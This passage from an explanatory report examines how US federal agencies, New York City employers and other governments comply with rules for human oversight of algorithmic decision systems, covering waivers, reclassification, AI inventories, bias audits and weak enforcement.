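The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, from a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly.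 The agency must normally publish a summary with the justification.

These conditions are fairly strict, but OMB only receives the report and does not have to approve the waiver. The second ground also becomes easier to meet as an agency comes to depend on its system. In the first year, the benefits agency could switch off the fraud model and go back to manual checks. If it then moves the staff who did those checks to other work, stopping the model becomes a serious impediment, and the agency has a better case for a waiver. An agency that wants to remain able to stop its system therefore has to keep paying for another way to do the work.

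When a software company discovers that its system does not meet the requirements, the draft of EN 18286 requires it to tell the relevant parties about the problem and what it has done in response, which may include disabling or recalling the system. CEN-CENELEC lists authorities, importers, distributors and deployers among those parties, but not affected people, so claimants again depend on the agency to tell them.

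### Should an institution have to prove that its oversight works?

Ben Green proposed shifting the main responsibility for oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved the justification.

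Under this plan, the national benefits agency would have to test reviewers at 72 seconds per flag and publish what share of errors they caught. Announcing that four people will check every flag would not be enough. If reviewers caught 10% of errors, the agency would have to hire more people, redesign the system or drop it. M-25-21 covers a small part of this. An agency must compare the AI's expected benefits with its existing processes and test the system before use, but it doesn't have to test the overseers or seek outside approval.

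Green's proposal would delay new algorithms, which harms people if the existing process is worse. A benefits office that wrongly refuses many claims by hand would continue to do so while it gathered evidence. Green's rule puts the burden of proof only on the new system. That seems right for a model that can stop somebody's income overnight, but excessive for one that sorts letters by urgency. An agency could shorten the delay by running the model on past claims, with reviewers under realistic time limits, before it affects anyone.

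Johann Laux (2024) shares this doubt about overseers but proposes several checks rather than a single approval. He borrows the idea of "institutionalised distrust" from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and let courts review officials because any official might be incompetent or corrupt, and these checks make it more reasonable to trust officials in general. Laux argues that organisations should likewise plan for some AI overseers to fail. He derives six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. At the benefits agency, caseworkers might write down their reasons, hold the oversight role for a fixed term and decide the most harmful suspensions in pairs.

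Collective decisions are the most doubtful of these, because they can weaken the sense of responsibility that a signature is supposed to create. In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared pairs with people working alone. The pairs were just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had not reported and to follow a wrong instruction. Laux's idea can still work if the checks differ. A caseworker who reads the file and an auditor who rechecks a random sample a week later have different information, and each is responsible for a separate job.

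## How organisations comply and how compliance is checked

Good governance produces documents such as signed risk assessments, training logs and minutes of board meetings. Most compliance checks start with these documents, and many examine nothing else. A checker can usually establish that a benefits agency has a review procedure, but finding out how many wrongful benefit suspensions the procedure catches takes more work, and few existing checks require it.

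### What the checkers look at

The simplest check is a public inventory, in which an organisation lists its AI systems and describes its own safeguards. US federal agencies publish one each year. The practice began with a 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote it into law, according to FedScoop. Nobody outside the agency has to confirm the entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not verify whether the systems on its list were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity systems listed was not.

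The AI Act relies on conformity assessment, in which a provider establishes that its system meets the legal requirements before selling it. For most Annex III uses, including access to public benefits, the provider does this alone, through a procedure called internal control. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The software company would check its quality management system, examine its technical documentation and confirm that it had designed the model as the documentation describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. An authority can ask for the fraud model's file later, but no outsider has to read it before the model affects claimants' payments. The assessment covers only the model and the company's processes, so it would not depend on how many caseworkers the agency employs.

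Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 requires an audit by an outside certifier. The auditors first read the organisation's documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. They return at least once a year, and the certificate expires after three years. In July 2025, ISO and IEC published a standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers should work out the length of an audit. This should make certificates more consistent, but auditors still check the management system, not the accuracy of individual decisions. The organisation also pays the certifier and proposes which parts of its work the certificate will cover.

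If an auditor picks 25 reviewed flags at random and finds a caseworker's note in every file, she can be 95% confident that at least 89% of all reviewed files contain a note. But she could find the same 25 signed notes even if the caseworkers missed seven in ten wrong flags.

Public auditors can go further because they can demand data and decide what to test. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Its framework covered governance, data, privacy and IT security. It did not test how often officials caught wrong outputs, so a system could pass even if its reviewers were poor at catching them.

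### Federal agencies after the April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave US agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when reporters asked 28 agencies about their progress and read the inventories they had posted:

| Agency | What it reported or published |
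|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answers in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. |
| Labor | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring still in progress and the independent review unfinished |
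| State | One high-impact use retired, and two with some practices complete but no information about appeals |
| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One use reclassified, and one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | An inventory with no risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

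The results are mixed, but the deadline had an effect. Veterans Affairs wrote 810 answers about tools such as software for reviewing colonoscopies, and withdrew some systems. Other agencies retired tools or published risk levels for the first time.

NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed two of them as incomplete. The State Department's missing appeal information is more serious for the public, because an appeal is the only one of the practices that a wrongly treated person can start.

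OMB gave agencies a year's notice of the deadline, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that they had been working on similar practices since March 2024. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because people knew the date was coming.

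### Reclassification and waivers in practice

An agency can meet the deadline without adding any safeguards. Suppose it has ten high-impact systems and has completed the practices for six. If it reclassifies two of the others and turns the last two into pilots, its compliance rate rises from 60% to 100%.

Reclassification can also correct a mistake. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA's was a records management system. Staff can use tools like these every day without basing any decision about a person on them, and how they use a tool matters more than its name. An agency that was too cautious at first would be right to change the label, but an outsider needs to see the agency's reasons to tell a correction from an evasion.

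Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined the 20 or so compliance plans that agencies had published that autumn. All but three described a process for granting waivers, but none disclosed an approved waiver. By April 2026 the Energy Department had a waiver exempting a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from the independent review, even though the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver.

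The small number of waivers could mean that agencies are complying, or that other ways of avoiding the duties are easier. An agency has to report every waiver to OMB, but it can reclassify a system by explaining the decision to its own chief AI officer. An agency that wants fewer duties therefore has a reason to reclassify a system instead of issuing a waiver.

### What Homeland Security changed in July

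Homeland Security posted its update more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the version from January. The department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had generally filled in the sections on safeguards. Several of the changes made it harder to follow what the department was doing:

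- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to a pilot, though the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It deleted those safeguard fields too, all of which had read "in-progress".
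- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process "not applicable".
- ICE listed a translation tool for the first time as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The January inventory had still described it as not yet in use.

The downgrade of the identity tool is hard to defend as an entry in a public record. The traveller's position hasn't changed, but readers can no longer see what the agency once considered necessary. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it perhaps the most troubling entry. He was more positive about the downgrade of a visa database with facial recognition, which the department did explain. The department says officers use the database as an advanced search function and not as a principal basis for decisions, an explanation that outsiders can at least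 dispute.

Marking an appeal "not applicable" is also questionable, because Bowman said the screening tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. The department might have meant that travellers can use an existing complaints process, which OMB allows, but in that case it could have named the process.

ICE also retired "Hurricane Score", a model it had used since February 2019 to score people in immigration proceedings from one to five on their risk of absconding. Retiring the model prevents any future harm from its use, but does not help people whose scores had already counted against them.

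The department had narrowed the category before. Under the earlier rules, it classed 33% of its 2024 uses as affecting rights or safety and later cut that to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards.

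### Counting safeguards across the government

The number of AI uses that federal agencies reported rose by nearly 70% in a year, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), which also found inconsistent reporting, missing details and unclear risk classifications.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register compiled from what agencies publish, lists 3,611 systems at 41 agencies, including 445 high-impact systems. About seven in ten agencies had stated nothing on each of the safeguards, in some cases because they have no high-impact AI to report on. The register also lists 16 "with an appeal process", but doesn't make clear whether these are systems or agencies. That would be less than 4% of the high-impact systems or 39% of the reporting agencies.

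The inventories were also incomplete before the present rules. When GAO checked the lists for the 2022 financial year, five agencies had provided comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two agencies had included systems they later decided were not AI.

MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although it was legally required to. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, and the agency did not identify any as high-impact, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general called in September for a governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. Agency officials had told GAO that the seven projects were at an early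 stage, so poor classification may not have harmed anyone yet.

### Employers under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

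The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assist[s]" an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law does not apply to an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, and neither the candidate nor the city can see those percentages.

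*Null Compliance* (2024) describes what job seekers could find five months after the law took effect. The researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These low percentages do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might have sent the notice by email. It might also have done the audit but decided that publishing it was too risky. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

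Employers have a financial reason to stay in that uncertain group. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, while a published audit that suggests discrimination could help someone bring a much larger case. The law made it easy to withhold audits for that reason, though the incentive doesn't prove that employers did so.

### Audits that follow the rules and reveal little

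For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list, and it produced 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the city's law sets no minimum. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

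Missing data make the ratios unreliable. Suppose another 50 applicants, all women, did not give their sex. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 40 in 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could in theory be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

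Some audits contained little information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets companies pool data from several users of a tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. A few auditors used test data, including randomly generated scores that cannot show whether the real tool favours anyone.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also leaves it to auditors, or to bodies that set standards for them, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For tools that score people, the audits report the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top 10%. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' shares is 1, even if the top 20 people are 12 men and 8 women.

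The audit does not measure human oversight, because the auditor calculates the tool's selection rates and not the recruiter's. The result would be the same whether a recruiter corrected a biased ranking or made it worse.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

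The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Because these are only potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one, the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. All 32 had already published an audit, so the review left out employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious breaches might be.

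According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is plausible, but the one about evidence is weak, because a department that receives few of the complaints about a problem will have little evidence of it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same figures.

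The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* had attributed the department's passive approach to the law, which it interpreted as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller held instead that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it.

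The approach may now be changing. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. It is too early to know whether more employers will publish audits as a result.

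The city has similar trouble keeping track of its own AI. A follow-up audit found that it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments were voluntary. City officials replied that their latest annual report documented a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, is supposed to handle complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six positions at the office but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

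### Canada, Britain and the Netherlands

Public records in other countries are incomplete too. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University compiled a register of about 300 automated tools in Canada's federal government. By then the government had published roughly 20 of the impact assessments that its directive on automated decisions requires. Most of the gap may be lawful, because the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions and exempts many older ones. The government published its own register of more than 400 systems in late 2025.

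British government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published by January. The committee could not say how many there should have been, because nobody had a full list of the tools.

The Netherlands Court of Audit got closer to a real compliance rate by surveying 70 central government bodies directly in 2024. They reported 433 AI systems. Only 5% were in the public algorithm register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half. Registration was voluntary at the time, so the 5% measures openness rather than lawbreaking. The figures also depend on what each body counted as AI.

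### What companies say about their own review

Company surveys can cover practices that appear in no public record, but they rely on the word of managers. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, runs and funds one of the best-known surveys. Its July 2024 survey, published in March 2025, had 1,491 respondents in 101 countries. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all its output before use, and about as many said that employees checked a fifth of it or less.

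A later round, in mid-2025, had 1,993 respondents. Nearly two-thirds of respondents at the companies reporting the largest gains from AI said their organisation had defined when a person must validate an output, compared with about a quarter of other respondents. Clear rules for review may help a company profit from AI, or well-run companies may tend to have both rules and profits.

McKinsey weights the answers by country but publishes no response rate, so readers cannot tell how far the results over-represent people with achievements to report. The respondents also described many kinds of work, and checking a fifth of the output may be enough for marketing slogans but far too little for benefit suspensions. A manager who reports that staff review everything may not know whether they spend three minutes or ten seconds on each item.

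### Why the gaps arise

Sometimes a policy is too vague for an organisation to know what compliance involves. New York State's eight-page AI policy refers agencies to federal policies for the details, and agencies are confused about what responsible use means, according to Government Technology's report on a state audit. The meaning of "AI" is also unclear. The US Interior Department complained of "skepticism and confusion" over the term's various meanings, and Smart Cities Dive reports that New York City's agencies still disagree on a definition. GAO found that OMB's guidance gave direction on two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified and did not fully address the other eight, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

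Organisations also avoid a rule when its scope depends on their own account of how they use a tool, as it does for New York employers and federal agencies. They usually say that a person makes the decision and the software only helps. This is often true, but someone outside the organisation should check a sample of these claims.

The explanation agencies give most openly is a lack of resources. Their 2025 compliance plans cited poor data, old IT systems, a shortage of skilled staff and tight budgets, often in almost the same words as the year before. An IT official at the Agriculture Department was blunter, calling it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argues that OMB's flexible approach makes this problem worse, because each agency has to build its own procedures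 and the smaller ones may not manage it. Her example is the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., which was still developing its waiver process and the procedures of its AI governance body.

The shortages are probably real, but an agency that lacks the resources to oversee a high-impact use of AI is supposed to stop that use unless it has a waiver. This may be difficult for agencies that introduced the AI to cope with having fewer staff.

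Agencies have less reason to close a gap when enforcement is weak. Like M-24-10, M-25-21 gives the public no rights, as OMB states in a footnote, so a claimant can't sue under it if an agency offers no appeal. Pressure has to come from OMB, Congress, auditors or the press, and it has not always been enough. Langevin cites a 2023 study whose researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI rules of the time. They also found that nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory despite using machine learning.

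The least visible gap is that organisations rarely measure the results of their oversight. An agency can fill in every field of its inventory by describing its testing, training, fail-safes and appeals, without stating what share of errors its reviewers catch. If no rule requires this figure, an agency gains little by paying to measure it, and the result may be embarrassing. Even an organisation that has closed the other gaps, with clear rules, enough staff and a strict regulator, can still not know how well its reviewers perform.

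### What an empty field shows

Suppose a federal benefits agency leaves the appeals field empty for its fraud model. A reader of the inventory can't tell which of these causes is responsible, but an inspector could find out:

| Possible cause | What the inspector could ask for |
|---|---|
| The agency decided that an appeal was not "appropriate", as the vague text allows | Its written reasons, and who approved them |
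| It plans to reclassify the model as not high-impact | A sample of cases showing how caseworkers used the flags |
| It has nobody to hear appeals | The staffing request, and what managers did with it |
| It expects no consequences | Any letters from OMB or auditors about the gap |
| It has an appeal process but no record of the results | The number of appeals, how many succeeded and why |

The empty field does show that the agency has not told the public about an appeal process in the place where people would look for it. A claimant who reads the inventory may conclude that she cannot challenge the suspension, even if a good process exists.

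A system's absence from an inventory is even weaker evidence. The January inventory described ICE's translation tool as not yet deployed, although it had been in use for about seven months. The public lists also leave out some sensitive uses. An agency can delete an entry without explanation, as Homeland Security did with an assistant for staff who answer travellers' questions, so anyone tracking changes has to save each version.

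Completed fields also need checking, because "Operators receive annual training" could describe a day of practice with planted errors or a ten-minute video. The benefits agency could make its entry far more useful by reporting how many flags caseworkers reviewed, how many suspensions they lifted, how many people appealed, and how many errors an independent recheck found in a random sample. Outsiders could then compare the figures from year to year and, if the agency stopped publishing one, ask why.
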